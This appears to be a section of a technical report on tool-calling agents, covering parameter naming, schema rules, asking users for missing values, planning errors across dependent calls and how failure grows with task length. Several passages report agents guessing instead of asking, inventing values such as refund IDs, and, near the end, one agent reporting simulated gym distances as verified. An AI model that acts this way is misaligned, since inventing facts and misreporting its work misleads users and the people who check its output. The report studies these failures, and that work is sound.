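### Clearer names and readable identifiers

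Developers can prevent some of these errors by changing the tool's design. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. It also recommends that tools return readable names or simple numbers instead of long random identifiers. Anthropic found that replacing these identifiers made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks by reducing invented values, but it published no figures.

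According to the same guide, frequent invalid-parameter errors suggest that a tool needs a clearer description or better examples. Valid calls can also reveal problems. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

PA-Tool automates the choice of names. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, start from the observation that small models often replace an unfamiliar name with one that seems more natural. PA-Tool therefore renames tools and parameters to suit the model:

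1. The model reads the description of a tool or parameter and proposes 32 names for it.
2. Each name gets a score, which is the number of other proposals that are nearly identical to it.
3. The name with the highest score replaces the original in the tool definition.

The score of a name sᵢ is

φ(sᵢ) = Σ_{j≠i} 1[d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 ℓ_max]

where d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other, and ℓ_max is the length of the longest proposal. Suppose there were only five proposals for the refund's `amount`: `refund_amount` twice, `refund_amounts`, `amount` and `total`. The longest has 14 characters, so names count as nearly identical if they differ by at most 2.8 changes. Each of the first three names has two close neighbours and scores 2, while `amount` and `total` score 0. PA-Tool breaks the tie by choosing the name closest to the one the model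 writes with greedy decoding.

A high score suggests that the model saw similar names often in training. In a test of this assumption, scores rose as four models were trained repeatedly on the same tool definitions. The API doesn't have to change, because software can translate the new names back to the originals.

The method improved the choice of tools much more than the choice of parameters on RoTBench, a set of 105 test cases with 568 tools. A case counts as correct for parameters only if the model chose the right tool and identified the right set of parameters for it.

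| Model | Correct tool, original names | Correct tool, PA-Tool | Correct parameters, original names | Correct parameters, PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 55.2% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1% | 68.6% | 17.1% | 18.1% |

With 105 cases, the last gain in parameters is one more correct case. Renaming only the parameters raised Llama3.2-3B from 20.0% to 23.8% but didn't help Llama3.1-8B.

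With PA-Tool, Llama3.1-8B named 80% fewer nonexistent tools on another benchmark, MetaTool. On the retail tasks of τ-Bench, where an agent must complete a customer's request over several turns, such errors fell only from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

Constrained decoding can prevent invented tool names more effectively than renaming the tools. Restricting Qwen2.5-7B to valid names raised its score for choosing tools on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for PA-Tool. Combining the two improved most results further. Larger models generally gained less from renaming, because they follow unfamiliar names more reliably. On MetaTool, names carefully chosen for Llama3.1-8B by two people with a software background scored within three points of PA-Tool's on every task.

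### Worked examples

A parameter can have a clear name and still leave it unclear how to format the value or when to include it. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets, whose schema defines the due date as a string. The model can't tell whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". The schema also doesn't show whether a user's ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345", or which tickets need an escalation level.

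In November 2025, Anthropic added a field for sample calls to the tool definition. For the ticket tool, one sample, for a critical fault, has full contact details and an escalation. Another, for a feature request, names the requester but has no escalation. A third, for an internal task, has only a title. The samples show the date and ID formats, as well as when to fill in the optional arguments.

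In Anthropic's internal testing, examples raised accuracy on complex parameter handling from 72% to 90%. The company didn't publish the test cases or name the model, so the gain may differ for other tools. When Xiong and colleagues removed the examples from tool documentation, task deviations rose from 0.7% to 11.5% of cases for ToolLLaMA and from 6.8% to 17.8% for Qwen2.5-Plus, but stayed close to baseline for the two GPT models.

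Examples take up tokens in every request. Anthropic recommends one to five per tool, with realistic data, and only where the correct use isn't obvious from the schema. They help little with simple tools or standard formats such as email addresses. Each example must satisfy the tool's schema, or the Anthropic API rejects the request.

### Conditional requirements

Some optional arguments become necessary only in certain cases. JSON Schema 2020-12, which MCP has supported in full since July 2026, can express such rules. If the shop needs a reason for every refund above 100, it can add this to the schema:

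```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 100 } },
  "required": ["amount"]
},
"then": { "required": ["reason"] }
```

A validator can now detect a missing reason on a large refund while still allowing small refunds without one. The keyword `dependentRequired` covers a simpler case, where including one argument makes another required. A schema can separate whole sets of arguments with `oneOf`. In Caldeira's toy bank, an internal transfer needs a destination account and a wire transfer needs international bank codes, and `oneOf` rejects a call that mixes them.

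Caldeira's test shows how such a rule helps an agent recover. After the validator reported that a large transfer lacked an approval code, the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, and the second call succeeded. But Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call because a capable model would often have included it, so the test does not measure how many errors the rule would prevent in practice.

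A conditional requirement, like an ordinary one, can lead a model to invent a value. Caldeira's agent had instructions never to make up an approval code, and the toy schema accepted only one published code. A real bank couldn't publish its codes in a schema, so its server would have to check that the approval was genuine.

### Asking the user

When a required value isn't in the conversation and no tool can provide it, the agent has to ask the user. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an untrained agent that guessed instead. A user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company, so the agent assumed Apple and added its stock. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too but left Apple on the list. After training with the paper's method, the agent asked for the company's name and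 made no calls until it had the answer.

*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave in everyday tasks, distinguishes five responses to missing information. An agent may:

- ask and wait for the answer
- ask but continue in the meantime
- continue and state its assumptions
- continue and treat its assumptions as facts
- leave out part of the work without explanation

Before issuing a refund, the agent should ask the user and wait for an answer, because stating an assumption won't recover money sent to the wrong customer. In a search, the agent may save the user time by stating its assumption and continuing.

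Current agents seldom ask users for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

Many of the questions were also poorly chosen. Of 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. On information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases but eventually met it in only 10. The simulated users caused some of the trouble, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task.

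Instructions strongly affect how often agents ask questions. When users asked to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm the action, compared with 16% when users told them to act. A shop could therefore tell its agent to confirm the order and amount before each refund.

Developers can also provide a tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives models a tool named `ask_user`, whose only required argument is the question, and a prompt that warns that the task may lack critical information. Such a tool also helps when a setting forces the model to call a tool, because the model can call `ask_user` instead of inventing an order number.

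Training can target the same skill. *StateAlign* (2026) creates practice cases by rewriting a user's message so that one value is missing. The rewrite must also remove anything that would let the model work out the value, such as an alias or a code. Otherwise, some cases would resemble the "Japanese language (ja)" request, where the model had no need to ask.

Software can also ask the user for a required argument that is missing or uncertain. In *System 1 agents* (2026), it shows a fixed prompt with the argument's name and the first 120 characters of its schema description, then puts the user's answer into the call. The model doesn't have to word the question, but the user reads text that the developer wrote for a model, so "The order number in your confirmation email, such as A1042" would be a better description than "order_id: string".

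## Planning errors across dependent calls

An agent whose calls are all well formed can still fail a task through planning errors, such as leaving out a call or making one too early.

### The refund as a dependency graph

A dependency graph shows each call as a point, with an arrow from call A to call B if B needs A's output. *GAP* (2025), a method for planning tool use, requires the graph to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. Calls in a loop could never run, because each would need another's result first.

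Suppose the shop gives its support agent three more tools. `list_refunds` shows what the shop has already paid back for an item, `get_customer` returns a customer's email address, and `send_receipt` emails a receipt for a refund. The kettle refund now takes five calls, joined by six arrows:

```
get_order      →  list_refunds    (the item's ID)
get_order      →  get_customer    (the customer's ID)
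get_order      →  create_refund   (the price and currency)
list_refunds   →  create_refund   (whether the shop has already paid)
get_customer   →  send_receipt    (the email address)
create_refund  →  send_receipt    (the refund's ID)
```

Only three of the 120 possible orders for these five calls are consistent with every arrow. All three start with `get_order` and differ only in when the agent calls `get_customer`.

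The arrow from `list_refunds` to `create_refund` carries no argument. The list determines whether the agent should make the refund at all, so nothing in the two schemas reveals the connection. For arrows that do carry data, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, express the rule as a formula. An agent can call a tool *T* only if

I(*T*) ⊆ *S*

where *S* is the set of data the agent has so far and I(*T*) is the data the tool needs. The call then adds the tool's output, O(*T*), so the new set is *S* ∪ O(*T*). For `send_receipt`, I(*T*) contains the refund's ID and the email address.

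The refund task can go wrong in five ways:

| Planning error | In the refund task | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Calling too early | The agent calls `create_refund` before it has the result of `list_refunds` | It can't know whether the shop has already paid |
| Skipping a step | The agent never calls `list_refunds` | The shop may pay twice |
| Repeating a call | The agent calls `create_refund` twice | The customer receives 99.80 euros |
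| Carrying a stale value forward | The customer corrects order number A1024 to A1042, but the agent refunds A1024 | The money goes to the wrong order |
| Stopping before the end | The agent stops after `create_refund` | The customer gets no receipt |

Repeating `get_order` would only waste time, so the harm from a repeated call depends on whether the tool changes anything.

### FuncBenchGen: synthetic functions with a hidden graph

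*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) measured planning errors across dependent calls with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates tasks from made-up functions. The functions are new each time, so no model can have seen them in training. The model receives the values of some variables, a list of functions and a target variable to compute. It isn't shown the graph of how the functions depend on each other, so it has to work out which outputs fit which inputs.

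FuncBenchGen builds each task in four steps:

1. It creates a chain of functions that ends at the target. The number of arrows in this chain is the graph's depth.
2. It adds the other required functions as inputs to those already in the graph, along with some extra arrows, without creating a loop or exceeding the depth.
3. It adds irrelevant functions. A connected one accepts the output of a required function, but the target doesn't need its result. A disconnected one has no link to the required functions.
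4. It turns each function into a tool definition with a random name, such as `func_yep`, and a description of its input and output types.

Two functions fit together if one's output has the same type and subtype as the other's input. Maekawa and colleagues chose this rule because matching variable names had made the tasks too easy.

Every variable has a three-digit value. A function returns the correct output only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise, such as when a model calls it too early, it returns a random number without an error message.

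The executor runs four checks on each call, in a fixed order, and the first one that fails determines the error type:

- **Function not found:** no function has that name.
- **Wrong number of inputs:** the call has too many or too few arguments.
- **Value not yet known:** the call needs a variable whose value the model has not yet obtained.
- **Incorrect value:** the model has obtained the variable's value, but the call contains a different one.

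Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks with 5, 10 or 20 required functions and up to 40 irrelevant ones. These are the shares of each error type:

| Model | Function not found | Wrong number of inputs | Value not yet known | Incorrect value | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% | 6,054 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 13,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4% | 0.2% | 69.1% | 28.3% | 5,756 |
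| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.9% | 81.3% | 17.9% | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 25.8% | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 3,597 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 8,560 |

At least two thirds of every model's errors were calls made too early. In the refund task, the equivalent would be calling `send_receipt` with a made-up refund ID. There were almost no schema violations, but the published example of a tool definition has strict mode turned on. If all the definitions did, OpenAI's API would have prevented most schema violations by OpenAI's models.

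The shares count faulty calls, not failed tasks, so a model that keeps guessing on one task adds many errors. They also omit failures where the model stops too early, because a check on individual calls can't detect the calls it never made. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 errors, yet it failed more than two thirds of the tasks with five required functions. It averaged 1.1 calls in those failures, so it had usually stopped before the end.

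### Depth, irrelevant functions and reminders

GPT-5's success rate fell from 72.5% with five required functions to 15.0% with twenty, and it also varied with the shape of the dependency graph. With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks at depth 1, where the other nine functions all feed directly into the target, but less than 30% at depths of 4 to 8. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 all did slightly better at depths 8 and 9 than at 5 to 7. At depth 9 the graph is a single chain, so the model doesn't have to keep track of separate branches.

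Connected irrelevant functions lowered success for every model. In the shop, a `create_invoice` tool that accepts a customer's ID would be connected but irrelevant, because the agent has that ID but doesn't need an invoice. With five required functions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65.0% of tasks when there were no irrelevant functions and 46.5% on average across all settings. Disconnected functions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success, but GPT-5 did better with them than with no irrelevant functions.

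One GPT-5 run shows how a connected but irrelevant function can cause an error. The model obtained a correct value with its fifth call, then called the irrelevant function with its seventh and used that function's output instead of the correct value in its ninth.

As a simple remedy, Maekawa and colleagues then had each function return its own output together with a list of all the variable values the model had obtained so far, including wrong ones from faulty calls. The list added no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five required functions and up to 40 connected irrelevant ones. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little or did slightly worse.

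A harness can do the same by adding the current order number, item ID, price and customer ID to each tool result. It should remove values that the customer has corrected, or each result will repeat the old order number, A1024.

These figures come from synthetic functions and 2025 models. The tasks are harder than most real ones because the functions have meaningless names and fail silently, whereas a real `get_order` would report an unknown order number. But AgentEscapeBench showed that newer models also struggle to pass values between tools.

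### CostBench: unmet prerequisites and changes of plan

CostBench's travel tools are also simulated, but the order of the steps is much easier to see. In each task, the agent identifies a traveller's preferences, searches for options, filters them in several steps and selects one. Every step needs the output of earlier ones. The prompt explains the order, and the tool names often number the steps.

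Some models still called tools whose prerequisites they had not met. For example, one searched for locations and then called the second filtering step without the first. Qian and colleagues counted these calls in 381 five-step tasks:

| Model | Unmet prerequisite | Wrong name or parameters | Repeated or unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 347 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 | 10 |
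| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In CostBench, about a fifth of calls from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were invalid, almost always because of an unmet prerequisite. GPT-5 made only one such call, although it had made thousands of premature calls in FuncBenchGen, probably because models are told the order of calls in CostBench but have to infer it in FuncBenchGen. Developers can therefore help strong models by describing dependencies in the prompt or tool definitions, but weaker models may ignore these descriptions.

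CostBench also tests whether agents can change their plans. Each tool has a cost, and some tools combine several steps, so many routes lead to the same result. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent takes exactly the cheapest route, which is a much stricter standard than completing the task. GPT-4o took the cheapest route in 13.65% of tasks but gave the right answer in 90.29% of the tasks where it reached the final step.

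During some tasks, Qian and colleagues changed the costs without telling the agent. GPT-5's score fell by about 20 points from 95.52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. In the hardest version of this test, GPT-5 scored 34.91%. When a tool stopped working and the agent was notified, the two models' scores fell by only about 5–10%.

Losing a tool changed the cheapest route more than the new costs did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Qian and colleagues suggest that an unannounced change is harder because the agent has to notice it before it can replan. The refund agent faces the same problem if an employee refunds the kettle just after the agent calls `list_refunds`. To find out, the agent would have to call `list_refunds` again before paying.

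### Faulty sub-plans and faulty actions

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning error in long tasks, sub-plan errors and action errors. In a sub-plan error, the agent breaks the goal into steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered. One database agent, for example, deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data. In an action error, the plan is sound but the agent chooses or carries out a single step wrongly.

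Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and a language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories. (One chart names the models as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) Planning errors, which include both sub-plan and action errors, were the largest category in all four domains:

| Domain | Failures due to planning errors |
|---|---|
| Robot arms | 94.9% |
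| Databases | 79.3% |
| Websites | 74.9% |
| Operating systems | 36.7% |

The robot figure partly reflects the set-up. The model wrote its whole plan before a simulator ran it, which left little room for other kinds of error. The robot and database tests were also small, with 78 and 53 failures.

Wang and colleagues identify sub-plan errors as the more serious problem because a bad early plan affects every later step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in software engineering and computer-use runs. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, made up 45.1% of the mistakes, and planning faults made up 24.0%.

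But only 35% of faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. By contrast, 69% of reasoning errors were new. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. Correcting each faulty action as it appears would therefore often leave its cause in place, which is a reason to work on the plan. Human annotators identified the mistakes, but language models classified them.

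### Writing the graph before the first call

ReAct, a widely used method, has the model choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. *GRAFT* (2026) points out that this method doesn't represent the dependencies between tools, so it can't guarantee a valid call order in advance.

The alternative is to write out the graph of tools and their dependencies before any tool runs. *Beyond ReAct* (2025) trains a separate planner model to produce this graph from a request, and reports better results than with sequential methods. Ordinary code can check the graph for loops, tools that don't exist and required arguments that have no source. It can also run independent calls in parallel, as GAP does.

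The graph's usefulness depends on how well its arrows capture the real dependencies between calls. *HyperAgent* (2026) finds many of them by matching each tool's output fields to other tools' input fields, and also records dependencies on the effects of earlier calls. A model then uses these links to plan the task. Field matching would show that the refund needs a price from `get_order`, but it would miss the shop's rule about checking earlier refunds, so a developer would have to add that arrow.

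A graph written in advance can also go out of date. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) addresses this by repairing only the part of the graph affected by a failure. It reports consistent gains for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three simulated benchmarks. However, the method still depends on the model to break the task down correctly, and it adds overhead to simple tasks. Xu and colleagues' ADaPT method avoids some of this overhead by acting step by step and planning in more detail only when a step fails.

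### Searching over plans

An agent can also compare several plans before choosing one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this in structured environments where the same action always has the same result. Agents that chose the best-looking next step left the correct path early and rarely recovered. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans but scores them step by step, had the same problem. Lookahead, which evaluates where a whole sequence leads, kept agents on the correct path much longer and helped them recover from errors.

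CostBench similarly found that models that listed more of the possible routes before acting found the cheapest one more often. But when the full graph and all costs are known, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can do this search instead of a language model. Qian and colleagues used it to compute the cheapest routes, which GPT-5 matched 74.79% of the time on eight-step tasks.

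Search requires a way to predict what a call will do, because an agent can't try several refunds and discard the results as it can with database queries. Xu and colleagues describe ARTIS, a method that explores risky actions in an internal simulator before the agent commits to one. Its usefulness depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system.

### Fixing the order in code

If developers already know the correct order, they can write it as an ordinary program and leave the model only the choices that require judgement:

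```python
order = get_order(order_id)
item = model_selects_item(order.items, customer_message)

if list_refunds(order_id, item.id):
    hand_over_to_staff()
else:
    refund = create_refund(order_id, item.price, order.currency)
    customer = get_customer(order.customer_id)
    send_receipt(customer.email, refund.id)
```

The model can still select the wrong item, but it can't skip the check for earlier refunds, pay twice or omit the receipt. It also can't use the order total instead of the kettle's price, because the code passes the price on. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code likewise controls the sequence, the branches and the tool calls, and the model reasons only within set steps.

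*LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives a general argument for this design. When a model decides what to do next, the software samples that decision from a probability distribution, so nothing guarantees that a loop will run exactly ten times, as it would if it were written in code. However, code guarantees only that the steps run as written, so a program with the wrong steps will repeat the same mistake every time.

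In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models business procedures, such as checking a customer's identity, and simulated tools that returned prepared responses. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, an MCP server released one instruction at a time, waiting for the model to report a result before releasing the next. The main comparison covered 15,475 runs in 13 areas of business.

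A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. The share of such runs rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. Correct answers from runs that hadn't followed the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%. Before the drop, such answers made up 31–49% of each model's correct answers on the identity checks.

This measure is lenient because it ignores call order and arguments. When Schabert and Peters required models to call every expected tool, two of the larger models did worse with step-by-step instructions. GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84%, and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%.

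The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 percentage points in correct answers that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points in overall accuracy. They could no longer look ahead or correct a step using the full procedure, which especially lowered accuracy on tasks with branches.

Writing the procedure more precisely had a larger effect than releasing it in steps. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 60.8% with the original text in its prompt and 82.6% with a version that named the exact tool for each step, gave decision thresholds and covered special cases. Releasing that version one step at a time lowered the score to 78.0%. A precise written procedure may therefore be enough for a capable model when an occasional skipped step is acceptable, but code needs to enforce the order of steps for a refund or an identity check.

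Developers don't have to write every workflow by hand. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the workflow code once. The code must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accurate output before deployment. It then runs with limited model calls. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) instead extracts workflows from successful agent runs. It puts token use at 10,000 to 50,000 for an agent-led run, 1,000 to 5,000 for a mostly fixed workflow, and zero for a workflow that runs entirely in code.

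A fixed workflow covers only the cases its developers anticipated. If the customer wants a new kettle instead of a refund, the program above has no branch for that request, so the shop has to pass it to an employee or to an agent that can plan its own calls.

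## How failure grows with the number of steps and varies between runs

An agent that plans its own tool calls has more chances to fail as a task gets longer. It may also complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next, so an average success rate doesn't show how reliable the agent is.

### The independent-step model

The usual argument about long tasks treats them as a series of steps that fail independently. If step *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, the agent completes all *k* steps with probability

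P(all *k* steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

When every step has the same success rate *p*, the chance of completing all *k* steps of a task is *p*ᵏ. An agent that gets 94.9% of its steps right would complete only about 35% of 20-step tasks (0.949²⁰ ≈ 0.35). To complete 90% of them, it would need to get 99.5% of its steps right.

Real steps may not be independent. The formula is still exact if each pᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. That chance can be higher than the step's success rate in isolation, for example because the agent has already learned how the API works. It can also be lower, because the agent has to find what it needs in a longer conversation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats independence as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

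### Testing the model on chains of API calls

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), Wan, Nourian and colleagues at Postman, which makes API software, compared this baseline with the results of 19 models on 467 tasks, with five runs per task. Each task starts with something broken. In one, a nightly job fails because its access token has expired. The error message includes a hint about how to get a new token, and the agent has to fetch a live reading and report its value and reference number.

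The tasks take place in 13 "worlds", each a simulated API with its own data. Some tasks have a single subtask, and others chain up to 20 subtasks in the same world, where a later subtask may need an identifier that an earlier one created. A run passes only if its calls leave the correct state and its final answer matches the reference, which a program checks field by field.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If it passed each subtask in a chain of 20 independently at that rate, it would pass 35% of the chains, but it passed 72.7%. For all 19 models together, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. This comparison covers nine of the eleven worlds that have full-length chains. In the other two, the grader checks steps that the instructions don't mention, and no model passed the 20-subtask chains. A reference solution passes them, so Wan and colleagues leave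 open whether these chains are unfair or just very hard.

They propose two reasons for the gap between prediction and result. One is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so an agent can pass a chain without completing every subtask. Successful runs on chains of 20 took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. The formula assumes that all 20 steps must succeed, but these chains often have fewer required steps.

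The other reason is correlated success. A model that handles the early parts of a world tends to handle the later parts too. For example, suppose an agent understands the API in half of its runs and gets 99.9% of steps right in those, but only 89.9% in the other half. Its average is still 94.9%. But the good runs complete 20 steps 98% of the time and the bad ones 12% of the time, so the agent completes 55% of the tasks, compared with 35% if every step had the same 94.9% chance of success.

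Wan and colleagues don't measure how much each reason contributes. The results therefore rule out the simple prediction for these chains, but they don't show that agents would do better than predicted on a task where all 20 calls must be correct.

### Failures in the final answer

Longer chains were still harder. The pass rate across all models fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on the chains of 20 subtasks in the nine worlds, or 61% with the two unsolved worlds included. In 169 (77%) of the 219 failed runs in the nine worlds, the agent had brought the system to the correct state and failed only on the final answer, with a wrong value, a missing field or no answer in the required form. The support agent would make the same kind of mistake if it refunded the kettle correctly but gave the customer the wrong refund number.

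However, 167 of those 169 failures occurred in two worlds, where the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of runs. The published figures imply that the models passed about 92% of runs on chains of 20 in the other seven worlds, almost the same as for single subtasks overall. Most of the drop from 93% to 74% therefore comes from two difficult chains. The 77% figure also reflects those two chains more than long workflows in general.

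The ranking of models is also uncertain because there are so few worlds. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 72.7% runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, and every model's interval overlaps every other's. The APIs are synthetic, and models from a single family generated the worlds and checked that each subtask was solvable. This could favour that family, although GPT-5.5 comes from a different one. Postman has published the tasks, the answer keys and all 44,362 transcripts, so outsiders can check the grading.

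Scores by capability rest on many more runs, because they combine tasks of all lengths. These are the pass rates for all models together, without the 18 tasks that no model passed:

| Capability | What the agent has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep execution | Carry information from one call to the next | 92.6% |
| Schema repair | Correct a request that the API rejected | 92.0% |
| Statefulness | Confirm that a change took effect | 90.8% |
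| Pagination | Read a list through to its last page | 89.6% |
| Error recovery | Wait and try again | 89.3% |
| Authentication | Renew an expired token during the task | 86.1% |
| Discovery | Choose the right one of several similar endpoints | 80.5% |

Models were better at repairing a malformed request than at choosing between similar endpoints. When an API rejects a request, it usually returns an error message with the reason, but a call to the wrong endpoint may return a plausible number and no error.

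### Evidence that length does extra harm

Albayaydh and colleagues concluded from their review that failure compounds non-linearly as tasks get longer. The independent-step model also predicts a non-linear decline in success, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a steeper one. Across ten language models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the independent-step model predicts that it would complete 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%.

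The paper's explanation is that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every part of a task has to succeed, the first uncorrected error already decides the outcome. Some parts must also be harder in a long task than in a short one. The paper has evidence of this for GLM-4.5 Air. The share of its runs that ended before it finished the first subtask, when no earlier subtask could have caused the failure, rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

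Early errors predict failure. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps each in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. It succeeded in 51% of all episodes but in about 3% of those where its first error came early. Part of this gap may arise because harder games cause both early errors and failures.

### Propagation loss

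To measure how much an early error harms later calls, a researcher has to compare the same call with and without earlier errors. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, did this in August 2026 with two rates:

- The clean-context rate *p* is the share of calls that are correct when the model receives a correct history of earlier calls.
- The free-running rate *g* is the share that are correct when the model continues from its own earlier calls, including any wrong ones.

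The propagation loss is the share of the clean-context rate that disappears when the model has to live with its own mistakes:

L = 1 − *g*/*p*

Each task was a chain of made-up functions. A function took a number and returned a new one, calculated with constants that the model couldn't see. The next function to call depended on whether the current number was odd or even. A call counted as correct only if it named the right function and copied the right number. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

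| Calls in the chain | Clean-context rate *p* | Free-running rate *g* | Propagation loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

With six calls, the model's own earlier mistakes cut its clean-context rate by about 69%. The growing context did much less harm, lowering *p* from 0.700 to 0.572. ALLaM-2 7B had almost the same loss with six calls, 68.4%, but it was barely doing the task because it tended to apply the odd-or-even rule backwards.

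Larger models made few errors that could affect later calls. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 calls. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear loss with four calls, but six of its seven errors were on the last call, so they could not affect later ones. With six calls, its loss was 0.190, measured on only 12 tasks. The loss of about 70% therefore applies to two small models on an artificial task.

### Why exact matching hides recovery

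Noorain and colleagues graded each call against a fixed reference and found that this method partly determines the result. Once the model calls the wrong function, it has a different number from the reference. It can't work out the correct numbers for the remaining calls because they come from the hidden constants, so every later call counts as wrong even if the model applies the rule perfectly from then on.

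None of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. Under this grading, a model that often recovers from errors gets the same score as one that never does.

This rule accounts for much of the measured loss. If a model had a rate of 0.572 on each of six calls and no call after an error could count, its free-running rate would average 0.215 and its loss would be 0.62. That is close to the measured loss of 0.686, and the calculation doesn't assume that an error makes the model worse at the task.

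To correct for this, the researchers gave credit to a call if it followed correctly from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. Suppose the support agent looks up order A1024 instead of A1042, reads a price of 30 euros and refunds 30 euros on A1024. Exact matching marks both calls wrong. The revised method marks only the lookup wrong, because the refund follows from what the agent found.

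On this measure, calls after an error were 15% less likely to be correct than calls before one for Llama 3.1 8B, and 32% less likely for ALLaM-2 7B. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Errors made the models somewhat worse at the task, but most of the loss arose because the models could not return to the reference. The revised score can't replace a check on the outcome, because an agent would get credit for correctly carrying out a refund on the wrong order.

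The difference in recovery helps explain why this study's results differ from APIFlow-Bench's. Postman's simulated APIs return informative error messages, and its grader doesn't fail an agent for a mistaken call that the agent then repairs, though it rules out shortcuts by requiring the answer to come from the right API response. Noorain and colleagues' functions return a plausible wrong number, and the agent has no way to correct it.

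### Where errors enter a long run

Agents often fail to recover from errors even when they have the information to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents divide up a task. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The most common origins were a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%) and a made-up fact, result or argument (26%).

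In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the wrong information. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the same wrong assumption, so the problem returned in another form.

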